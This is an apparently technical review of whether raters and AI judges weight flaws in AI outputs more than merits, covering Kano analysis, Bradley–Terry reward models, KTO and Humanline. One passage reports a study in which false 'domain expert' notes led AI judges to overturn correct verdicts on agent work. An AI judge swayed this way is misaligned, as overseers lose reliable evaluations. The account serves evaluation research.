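Low₁ is 1 if the customer rated the first attribute low and 0 otherwise, and High₁ is 1 if they rated it high and 0 otherwise. The coefficient p is the penalty for poor performance and r is the reward for good performance, both compared with middling performance. If low accuracy reduced satisfaction by 30 points out of 100 and high accuracy raised it by 5, accuracy would look like a must-be quality. If a low rating for anecdotes reduced satisfaction by 4 points and a high rating raised it by 20, anecdotes would look like an attractive quality.

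Comparing the satisfaction penalty for low ratings with the reward for high ones is only fair if both groups are equally far from the middle. Suppose satisfaction rises by exactly 2 points for every step on a nine-point accuracy scale. If the low ratings average 3, the middle ones 7 and the high ones 9, the penalty is 8 points and the reward is 4. The researcher would conclude that flaws count double, but the difference arises because most of the products were rated near the top of the scale. Even with equal distances, diminishing returns could make the penalty larger than the reward.

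Lin and colleagues describe other criticisms of the method: skewed ratings can distort its results, and it cannot show how satisfaction changes within each group. They used logistic regression instead and tried it on bicycle users' satisfaction.

Because the equation is a simple sum, it also can't represent a quality that leaves customers dissatisfied when it is poor, however good the others are. Lin and colleagues cite work by Tontini and colleagues that found this pattern for "must-be" qualities, the basic ones customers expect. Customers stayed dissatisfied with poor performance on these even when the other qualities were excellent.

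Expectations rise as assistants improve, so a penalty–reward regression on last year's ratings may also misclassify the attributes of this year's assistants. A researcher could avoid the problem of unequal steps by writing low, middle and high versions of an AI answer and asking each rater which one they would normally expect.

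## Do raters of AI outputs weight flaws more than merits?

Most preference data can't answer this question. Suppose a study shows raters only right and wrong answers. A right answer earns a reward r and a wrong one incurs a penalty p, so the chance that raters choose the right one is:

P(right over wrong) = σ(r − (−p)) = σ(r + p)

If raters choose the right answer 82% of the time, the reward for a right answer (r) and the penalty for a wrong one (p) add up to 1.5. The reward could be 0.5 and the penalty 1, or the other way round, and collecting more votes would not show which. A regression on these choices gives one coefficient for accuracy, which is the sum r + p.

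### What a test needs

A researcher can separate reward from penalty by adding a neutral level. If the question is when construction of the Berlin Wall began, the neutral answer could decline to give a year. Suppose raters prefer the right year to declining 73% of the time, and prefer declining to the wrong year 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are gaps of 1 and 2, so the penalty is twice the reward. The model then predicts a gap of 3 between the right year and the wrong one, which means raters would prefer the right year 95% of the time. The researcher can check this by showing raters that pair.

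A ratio of 2 could reflect either loss aversion with λ = 2 or diminishing returns. If a wrong year is worth 0, declining to answer 2 and the right year 3, going from a wrong year to declining adds 2, while going from declining to the right year adds only 1. These values would be sensible, since a wrong year can mislead someone and a missing one only sends them to look elsewhere.

To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher also has to move the reference point. For example, the researcher could randomly assign each rater to practise first with an assistant that always gives the right year, one that always declines, or one that always gives a wrong year. The table shows what loss-averse raters would then choose if λ is 2 and each step (from wrong to declining, and from declining to right) is worth 1 as a gain.

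| What raters have come to expect | Choose the right year over declining | Choose declining over the wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| The right year | 88% | 88% |
| Declining | 73% | 88% |
| A wrong year | 73% | 73% |

Under diminishing returns, all three groups would make the choices in the middle row, because the value of an answer doesn't depend on what raters expect.

Seeing many errors during practice may also make raters look harder for them, so it would be best to mark the errors in the test answers. And raters may judge an error by how it ranks among those they have seen, as people seemed to do with sums of money in Walasek and Stewart's experiments. That would change their choices even without loss aversion.

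Raters must also see the neutral level as neutral. Suppose they find refusals irritating, which lowers the value of declining by 0.5. Without the irritation, the gaps would have been 0.5 and 2.5, and the ratio 5 instead of 2. An answer that says when the Wall fell but not when construction began may be a better midpoint, because it omits the fact without refusing.

### Why paired comparisons can hide loss aversion

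A second obstacle arises if raters use each answer as the reference point for the other. Let a be the total value of A's advantages over B, and d the total value of its disadvantages, both measured as gains. Judged against B, answer A is worth a − λd. A's disadvantages are B's advantages, so B judged against A is worth d − λa. The difference between them is:

(a − λd) − (d − λa) = (1 + λ)(a − d)

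Whether this is positive depends only on whether a is larger than d, so loss aversion can't change which answer most raters prefer. It multiplies every weight by the same amount, which makes choices more consistent but doesn't change the trade-off rates.

In the first Berlin Wall example, A's correct date was worth 1.25 as a gain, and B's background and friendly tone were worth 1.5, so a − d is −0.25. If λ is 1, the difference in value is −0.5 and raters choose A 38% of the time. If λ is 2, the difference is −0.75 and they choose A 32% of the time. But raters with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and a third less random variation in their choices would also choose A 32% of the time, so no amount of such data would be enough to estimate λ.

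The order of the answers could provide a way around this. Suppose raters use only the first answer as their reference point and λ is 2. They then choose A 73% of the time when it comes first and 15% of the time when it comes second. A simple liking for whichever answer comes first could produce the same two figures, but the explanations differ for pairs of similar answers. Under loss aversion, the first answer's advantage is:

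(λ − 1)(a + d) / 2

This shrinks towards zero as the answers become more alike, while a simple liking for the first answer would stay the same.

Researchers can also have raters score one answer at a time. Raters then have no second answer to compare it with, so their reference point has to come from elsewhere, such as their experience with other assistants. However, an answer that already scores 6 out of 7 can gain only one point but lose several, so a flaw could seem to count for more than a merit just because of the scale.

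### What studies of errors have measured

No published study of AI outputs seems to have both included a neutral level and varied the reference point. Several have measured how much raters penalise different flaws, which is a narrower question.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark which of ten types of error each output contained, and another group score the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score using a lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients to zero.

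Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request also lowered scores, but by much less. The four rarest types of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so this is poor evidence that raters don't mind them.

Each error in this regression is either present or absent, so its coefficient combines the penalty for having the error with the reward for avoiding it. The list also contains no merits to compare the errors with. But the result shows that declining can be a bad choice of neutral level. If refusals lower scores more than factual errors do, declining scores below a wrong answer instead of between a wrong answer and a right one. Refusals also lowered scores in PRISM.

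Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers in about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena on 29 properties, including the numbers of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then used regression to predict people's votes, and the choices of 32 language models, from which answer did better on each property. The table shows how often an answer with fewer errors of one kind would win if the answers were otherwise equal, averaged over types of question.

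| Who chose | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest figure among the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

People hardly responded to minor or moderate errors. When the results are converted to coefficients, severe errors counted about five times as much as moderate ones. People also clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits.

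Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are, but this depends partly on the type of request. On questions that required knowledge, people most favoured responses with fewer severe errors, whereas on requests for advice they most favoured rich information, length and good formatting. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is unfair to people because GPT-4-Turbo supplied the error labels. When choosing between responses, it could probably recognise the errors it had labelled, but a person might easily have missed them. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the error labels and agreed with 85.1% of them.

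This regression can't detect an asymmetry either, because it gives an advantage and a disadvantage the same weight.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, controlled the errors themselves. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs and introduced one error into each by changing a single character. The error was in the person's age or gender, or in the type or colour of their clothing. Twenty-five students scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Sometimes they saw the photograph, and sometimes a correct description instead. Four language models did the same task, although two of them could only read text. These are the average scores when the photograph was visible:

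| Error in the description | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.2 | 36.7 | 25.4 |
| Clothing colour | 32.7 | 47.9 | 28.8 |
| Age | 52.8 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Clothing type | 53.4 | 58.8 | 34.6 |

Students penalised a wrong colour about 20 points more than a wrong age, while GPT-4o penalised the two about equally. The two text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, also penalised colour errors lightly. Doubao ranked the errors most like the students did, but most of the differences between its scores for them were not statistically significant.

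The students' ranking may not generalise. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2020) found that people judged colour errors most severe and age errors least severe. Sun and colleagues suggest that working in a laboratory, or not seeing the correct description beside the photograph, may have changed the scores.

Every description the students scored had exactly one error, so the results can't show whether an error counts for more than a merit. But image descriptions would be good material for testing this. A researcher could show raters a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt with three descriptions: "a man in a yellow shirt", "a man in a shirt" and "a man in a red shirt". These differ by at most one word, the second is neutral without being a refusal, and raters can see the error in the third. To move the reference point, the researcher could vary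 whether the descriptions in the practice round usually mention colour and whether they get it right.

### Satisfaction with ChatGPT and delegation to AI

Young, Lee and Hong (2024), in *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, used Kano's questionnaire with 200 people to classify aspects of ChatGPT's service as must-be, one-dimensional or attractive qualities. Improving attractive qualities had a strong influence on satisfaction, while improving must-be qualities had a weak one.

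This might seem to be evidence that merits count for more than flaws, but it largely follows from the definitions, since a must-be quality adds no satisfaction when it is good. Kano studies therefore usually compute two coefficients for each attribute:

satisfaction = (A + O) / (A + O + M + I)

dissatisfaction = (O + M) / (A + O + M + I)

The letters are the numbers of people whose answers make the attribute attractive (A), one-dimensional (O), must-be (M) or indifferent (I). If 20 people in 100 treat accuracy as attractive, 30 as one-dimensional, 40 as must-be and 10 as indifferent, its satisfaction coefficient is 0.5 and its dissatisfaction coefficient is 0.7. A company needs both coefficients to see the asymmetry, because if it looked only at satisfaction it would underestimate the value of improving accuracy.

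The questionnaire compares having a feature with not having it and doesn't vary what people expect, so an attribute could look like a must-be quality because of either loss aversion or diminishing returns.

*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* describes experiments that varied whether people saw an outcome as a gain or a loss, though they studied the use of AI, not the rating of its outputs. Participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned them money, they strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had performed better. When they started with money and lost some for poor performance, they chose the two at similar rates.

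The researchers attribute this to greater situational awareness when people stand to lose money. If so, the prospect of a loss made participants consider the options more carefully, which is different from giving losses more weight. Similarly, raters who lose part of a bonus for every error they overlook might check answers more thoroughly than raters who earn the same amount for every error they find. The first group's choices would then penalise errors more, even if they minded each error no more than the second group did.

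### Not noticing an error and not minding it

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how many errors raters overlook. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of a smaller sample. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

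| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about one in five of the flawed ordinary answers and one in eleven of the flawed assertive ones. The people who gave overall scores may have noticed even fewer errors because, unlike the crowdworkers, they had no instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

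The low weight on factual errors is weak evidence that raters don't mind them, because raters may not notice them. Almost anyone can recognize a refusal, so if only one rater in five notices a factual error, a refusal that raters mind equally would seem to count five times as much against an answer. The crowdworkers also agreed much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

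An error that raters miss can even count as a merit, because they treat the wrong fact as a right one. Suppose, as before, that the right year beats declining by 1 and declining beats a recognised error by 2. If a fifth of raters recognise that a year is wrong, 12% of that fifth choose it over declining. The rest think the year is right, and 73% of them choose it. Overall, raters choose the wrong year 61% of the time, although every rater would penalise a recognised error twice as heavily as they reward a correct fact.

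Negativity bias would not necessarily help raters notice factual errors. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment in which people took longer to name the colour of a word when the word named an undesirable trait, apparently because such words attract attention. An insult or a refusal in an AI answer might attract attention in the same way. But a wrong year doesn't stand out, so raters won't react to it unless they already know the date or look it up.

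Drawing attention to errors may increase their weight. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the crowdworkers who had just checked for errors. These scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's scores were. Some of this could be because people tried to keep their scores consistent with the errors they had marked. A poor overall impression could also have led people to mark errors that weren't there. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rated it worse for factual accuracy, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

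To measure only how much people mind an error, researchers have to tell them about it. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, asked people how they would react to different kinds of AI mistake. They were more willing to use the AI again after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination (invented content). However, they called the mistake minor in about 40% of reactions to biased answers, compared with 18% of reactions to factual errors. People can therefore call an error minor and still be reluctant to use the AI again, so a trainer who wants to know how much an error matters should decide in advance which of these reactions to measure.

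### Do AI judges share the pattern?

Researchers can test AI judges more easily than people, because the same judge can score thousands of slightly different versions of an answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compared scores for 4,500 original samples with scores for 63,000 altered ones. The alterations added superficial cues that might make an answer seem better or worse. For all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations, while favourable cues had almost no effect on average.

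The paper compares this to negativity bias and says the judges behave as if they start from a default score. Scoring the original answer provides a middle level, which most studies of human raters lack. But the asymmetry could also arise if the adverse cues were stronger than the favourable ones, or if the original answers scored too close to the maximum to gain much. Repeating the test with mediocre answers would show whether favourable cues have more effect when scores have more room to rise.

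*Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) found a similar imbalance in GPT models that assessed image descriptions. The models favored detecting wrong content over confirming right content by a ratio of between 2:1 and 2.2:1. This ratio measures detection, so it doesn't show how much the models deduct for an error they find.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that can investigate before reaching a verdict. Each judge saw a record of an AI agent's steps on a task and had tools to inspect the result, such as database search. The researchers first collected verdicts without a hint, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it failed, or succeeded. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict, across four judges.

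| Tasks | Note says the work failed | Note says the work succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work. The exception was the set of software tasks. The researchers suggest that these tasks, which are widely used, may have leaked into the judges' training data, and that the passing tests in the agents' records may have been harder to argue against.

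The software tasks also make up most of the data, so each judge's results depend on whether they are included. Across all tasks, the note about failure had the larger effect on Claude Opus 4.7 (43% against 25%) and GPT-OSS-120B (36% against 13%), but a slightly smaller effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10% against 12%) and Qwen3-235B (23% against 28%). Without the software tasks, it had the larger effect on all four.

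However, the two notes differed in more than direction, because one said that the agent had left some requirements unmet and the other said that it had met all of them. A judge needs only one fault to justify failing the work, but has to explain away every fault to justify passing it. In one example, an agent had to identify musical instruments in a museum and called an erhu a huqin, which is the name of the erhu's family. Without a note, the judge accepted this in two of three runs. With a note saying that the work had failed, it noticed the same thing but counted it as an error and failed the whole answer. A judge that lets one error veto an answer would be easier to push toward failing work than toward passing it, even if it had no loss aversion. Tasks with a single requirement would remove this difference between the notes.

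A general tendency to answer "no" could have a similar effect. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) found that models of the time said "no" too often, and with more confidence, on yes-or-no questions that required complex reasoning. A judge with this tendency would be more likely to say that an agent failed when asked whether it succeeded. Researchers could check for this by asking half the time whether the agent failed, so that "no" becomes the favourable answer.

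AI judges aren't always too harsh, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that AI judges of computer code tend to give too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave 2. In another, the judge failed an agent for not pointing out a stray punctuation mark, but the human reviewer considered a three-year commercial commitment in the same material far more important. Like human raters, these judges seem to respond most to what is easy to see. Replacing people with an AI judge may therefore increase the penalty for trivial flaws without increasing it for serious ones.

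## How can a reward model represent unequal weights on gains and losses?

If raters penalise flaws more than they reward merits, an assistant will learn this only if the reward model can represent it. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model often can. The formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, but it doesn't restrict how the scores depend on the answers. The regressions described so far gave each attribute a single weight, whereas a reward model is a large neural network and can learn a curve, a threshold or a kink in the relationship between an attribute and the score.

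The last section described raters with a λ of 2 who expected the assistant to decline to say when construction of the Berlin Wall began. A reward model can reproduce their choices exactly by scoring the wrong year −2, declining to answer 0, and the right year 1. The extra weight on losses can also differ between prompts, so that an error about a loan application lowers the score more than an error about the Wall.

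To learn the kink, the reward model needs preference data that include the middle level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format and refusals but not subtle truthfulness. Only differences between scores matter, so scores of −2, 0 and 1 are equivalent to 8, 10 and 11. The data can therefore show where the slope changes, but not whether raters see everything below that point as a loss or simply value each further improvement less.

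### When the reference point moves

A reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it fails when the value of an answer depends on something else, such as the rater's expectations. In the first Berlin Wall example, raters who expected correct dates preferred the short, correct answer A by 1 point, while raters who were used to errors preferred the fuller, flawed answer B by 0.25. The first group would choose A 73% of the time and the second group 44%. If each group supplies half of the preference data, A wins 58% of the votes and the reward model learns that A is better by 0.34. That gap is wrong for both groups, and collecting more votes would not correct it.

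A trainer could add the missing information to the input, such as which assistant the rater had been using. The reward model could then learn both gaps, but the trainer would have to decide whose expectations to assume when scoring new answers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. People often form a preference only when asked for it, so framing, order and irrelevant alternatives can change what they choose. According to the paper, training on such choices can still be defensible. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts and the variation reflects legitimate considerations, the rater weakly prefers A. A single score can capture this average, but not which contexts favour B.

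The other answer on the screen can be part of the context too. Suppose raters judge each answer against the one beside it and become less sensitive as the difference grows, so that one extra step of detail is worth 0.5 but two extra steps are worth only 0.71 (0.5 × √2). Raters then choose two steps over one in 62% of comparisons, three over two in 62%, and three over one in 67%. No set of scores fits all three figures, because the two gaps of 0.5 add up to 1, which would predict 73% for the last pair.

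Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for scores to exist. Let ℓ_AB be the log-odds of choosing A over B, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). For any three answers, a set of scores can match the choices only if:

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0

The same must be true of longer loops. The example about detail violates the condition, because the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.71 = 0.29. This violation comes from diminishing sensitivity to differences. Loss aversion alone doesn't violate the condition when raters use each answer as the reference point for the other, because it multiplies every gap by the same amount, as the previous section showed, and the gaps still add up.

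Xing tested this condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each model as an item with one score. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The misfit is therefore probably real, but it is very small, losing about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after a rough correction for noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the evidence for a misfit weakened (p = 0.06). Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused the misfit.

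A trainer who finds larger violations can use a model that reads both answers together and outputs the chance that one wins. *Generative Reward Models* proposes such a model, which doesn't assume that each answer has its own score. It could represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes is impossible under Bradley–Terry. But the model would still lack a rater's expectations from earlier conversations unless the trainer added them to the input.

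### A prospect-theory model of the rater

Researchers can also build loss aversion into the model of how raters choose. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, did this for robots that move among pedestrians. Each action A can lead to several outcomes, and outcome i has probability p_i and an ordinary value u_i, which is a weighted sum of its features. A standard learner assumes that people judge an action by its expected value:

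V(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The risk-aware learner puts each outcome through prospect theory's value function v, with reference point r, and replaces the probabilities with decision weights π_i:

V(A) = π₁v(u₁ − r) + π₂v(u₂ − r) + …

Both learners then use the Bradley–Terry formula, P(A over B) = σ(c[V(A) − V(B)]), where c measures how consistently people choose. The decision weights come from a function that exaggerates small probabilities:

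w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Suppose an action ends in a collision once in 50 runs. With the exponent of 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses, w turns the 2% chance into a weight of about 8%. If λ is 2.25, and leaving aside the curvature of v, the collision counts almost nine times as heavily as it would in an expected value. At a 50% chance of collision, it counts only about twice as heavily. A standard learner can respond only by raising its weight on collisions, and no single weight is right for both cases.

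Tung and colleagues tested the two learners in a simulation. The robot had seven possible actions, and the researchers simulated each one 50 times per scene. They recorded five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress, smoothness and collisions. Artificial users then compared pairs of actions. Some used expected values, some used Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and some were more extreme, with a λ of 3. The researchers measured regret, the value a user loses when the learned model picks the action instead of the user.

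When the simulated users followed prospect theory, the risk-aware learner had substantially lower regret than the standard learner, and its regret stayed lower and kept falling with more data. This test favoured the risk-aware learner, since its equations had the same form as those that generated the choices. The standard learner did better when the users followed expected values, because the risk-aware learner's extra parameters made it learn less efficiently. No people took part, so the results are not evidence of the size of λ in real raters.

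The method also doesn't transfer directly to text, because a rater reading a finished answer is choosing between lotteries only in the sense of being unsure whether the answer is correct. The probability weights would then apply to that uncertainty, which a trainer would have to measure separately.

### What raters are assumed to notice

Xing's main model has no loss aversion. It assumes that a choice depends on how much attention the rater pays to the difference between two answers:

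log-odds = default + attention × value gap

The value gap is the difference the rater would see after considering everything relevant. Attention multiplies this gap and can't be negative. The default covers influences such as reading order and eye-catching formatting. If the default is zero, a gap of 0.2 with attention of 1 and a gap of 2 with attention of 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.2, so raters choose the better answer 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would assign both pairs the same small difference in reward, although the second could involve a serious error that is hard to spot.

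Uneven attention could easily be mistaken for loss aversion. If raters give flaws an attention weight of 1 and equally important merits 0.5, flaws will seem to count twice as much. Factual errors could just as easily seem to count for less than they do, since visible merits such as length are easier to notice. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults, so more votes or a larger reward model wouldn't separate them either. Any set of values fits the data if the defaults are free to vary.

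The multiplier can't explain every effect of raters missing an error. With a default of zero, inattention can only move choices towards 50%, so the better answer never loses on average. But an answer with a wrong year can beat one that declines, as in the last section, when enough raters believe the year is right. Xing's model has to include that mistaken belief in the default, along with reading order and formatting, which makes the default hard to interpret.

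Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair scores Y above X. This could happen if X's advantage over Z were accuracy, which is hard to check, and Y's advantage over Z were clear formatting.

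One remedy is to record response times as well as choices. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits each), but response times carried more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A quick, evenly split vote on two AI answers might therefore mean something different from a slow one, but judging angles is very different from judging text.

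### Replacing weights with any increasing function

If raters score each attribute as well as the whole answer, a researcher can estimate how they combine the attributes without assuming a sum or a prospect-theory curve. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a better score on one attribute never lowers the overall score:

overall score = f(accuracy, detail, tone, …) + noise, where f never decreases in any attribute

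The function f can have kinks, thresholds and interactions. For example, it can rise steeply with accuracy when accuracy is poor and be flat when accuracy is good, or it can give no credit for detail until the answer is accurate.

Suppose raters give 1 to an answer that is both accurate and detailed, and 0 to the other three combinations. The best-fitting sum is −0.25 + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × detail, where each attribute is 0 or 1. This sum gives an inaccurate answer 0.25 if it is detailed and −0.25 if it is not. An assistant trained on it would be rewarded for adding detail to wrong answers, although the raters score both kinds 0. An increasing function can fit all four scores exactly. Kitch and Shah prove that for some increasing functions, even models with a separate curve for each attribute and interactions between attributes can do about as badly as random guessing.

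Such flexibility needs a lot of data, so their method minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for differing from a linear model. It uses held-out data to set the size of the penalty. If raters do add up attributes, the fitted model stays close to linear.

In simulations, the method performed about as well as linear regression when the true function was linear, and much better when it wasn't. One of the non-linear functions was the minimum of the attributes, which scores an answer by its worst attribute. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, where guests score aspects such as rooms and location, the method cut the reducible error (the part a better function could remove) by up to 69% compared with linear regression. Most of the total error was noise or disagreement between guests, so predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly.

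Kitch and Shah also applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, whose reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation. Contribution had by far the most influence on the overall score. Under a simplified model of the conference, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the three scores the way reviewers do on average. A similar comparison between people who rate AI outputs could identify which of them treat inaccuracy as disqualifying and which treat accuracy as one merit among several.

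The method has limits as a reward model. It assumes that more of an attribute is never worse, which may be false for length because readers can find an answer too long. The function also has no input for what the rater expected, so it can't separate loss aversion from diminishing returns, and neither can a Bradley–Terry score.

### KTO, term by term

Other researchers put the asymmetry in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced the best-known method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It works on single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up or down. It has no separate reward model. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier method that trains an assistant directly on chosen and rejected answers, it uses the change in an answer's probability as the reward:

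r = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

loss = average of (λ − v), where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the label

- π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive.
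- The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the assistant's own answers, which measures how far it has drifted from the starting model. Computing this exactly is slow, so the researchers pair each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace negative results with zero.
- The logistic function σ stands in for prospect theory's power curve, which made training numerically unstable. It flattens out for large gains and losses, and β controls how soon.
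- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers.

Suppose a rater labels answer A desirable and answer B undesirable. A has 40 tokens, each now 35% more likely, so r is about 12. B has 80 tokens, each about 9.5% less likely, so r is about −8. Let z₀ be 2 and β be 0.1, the recommended default. Then A is 10 above the reference point and B is 10 below it, so the sigmoid term for both is σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73. If both weights are 1, each answer adds 0.27 to the loss. If the trainer doubles λ_U, B adds 0.54, and training pushes B down twice as hard as it pushes A up.

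Doubling λ_U isn't quite the same as loss aversion. In prospect theory, λ applies to everything below the reference point, whereas in KTO, λ_U applies to every answer labelled undesirable, even if its r is above z₀, and the slope is the same at equal distances above and below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this difference but expect the two to correspond at the end of training, when all undesirable answers should be below the reference point and all desirable ones above it.

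When raters disagree about an answer, KTO's weights set the share of raters who must approve of it before KTO raises its probability, whatever the raters' individual attitudes to loss. If a share p of raters call the answer desirable, KTO raises its probability when λ_D × p is larger than λ_U × (1 − p). With equal weights, the answer needs approval from more than half the raters. If λ_U is twice λ_D, it needs approval from more than two thirds.

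Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure these weights from raters. Both are 1 by default, and the paper recommends adjusting them for the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, n_D and n_U:

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, the weight on undesirable examples (λ_U) would be 1 and the weight on desirable examples (λ_D) would be between 10 and 15. The researchers chose this range because it gave the best results. After adjusting for the numbers of examples, desirable answers get at least as much weight as undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give them less. The researchers suggest that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing toxicity may need more weight on undesirable examples.

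The table shows how the weights affected a model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback.

| Weight on undesirable answers relative to desirable ones (λ_U / λ_D) | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A ratio of 2, close to the usual estimate of loss aversion for money, gave the worst reasoning score. This isn't evidence against loss aversion in raters, because the benchmarks measure whether solutions are correct, not how people value answers.

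The reference point, z₀, also helped, since setting it to zero lowered the two scores by 4.0 and 3.6 points. But z₀ comes from the assistant's probabilities, not from what raters expect. If raters get used to correct dates and start to mind errors more, z₀ won't change as a result.

KTO still works well as a training method, matching or exceeding DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it did better than DPO even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. This doesn't show that KTO's value function matches people's, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people's value function for money almost certainly differs from how they judge text. They also prove that, with a fixed reference point, two reward functions can predict identical Bradley–Terry choices while implying different values, so a good fit to preference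 data can't confirm the value function.

The paper also argues that DPO already resembles prospect theory, because its implied value function is steeper for losses than for gains, with the rejected answer as the reference point. The slope 1 unit below that point is 2.7 times the slope 1 unit above it. But the ratio approaches 1 closer to the reference point, so the difference comes from smooth curvature, not a kink. Any Bradley–Terry fit has the same shape, even if the raters have no loss aversion, because training corrects the model most strongly where its predictions are most wrong.

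*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* adapts the KTO loss to robots, with separate weights for safe and unsafe behaviour. These weights depend on the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and on a setting the trainer chooses, so they don't measure people's attitudes either.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO leaves out prospect theory's probability weights, on the grounds that people never see the full range of what a language model might write. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds these weights. It suggests that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs and underestimate how often it produces typical ones, as they do with the outcomes of monetary gambles. If so, training should use outputs in the proportions that people perceive.

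They prove that clipping, a feature of common reinforcement-learning algorithms, is a special case of such reweighting. Clipping ignores further changes in a token's probability once they pass a limit, and researchers introduced it simply to keep training stable. A humanline version of DPO, KTO or the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO makes two changes:

1. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with the assistant as it was one step earlier.
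2. It clips the ratio of each token's probability under the assistant to its probability under the reference model, before calculating the loss. For following instructions, the best range was 0.22 to 4.48.

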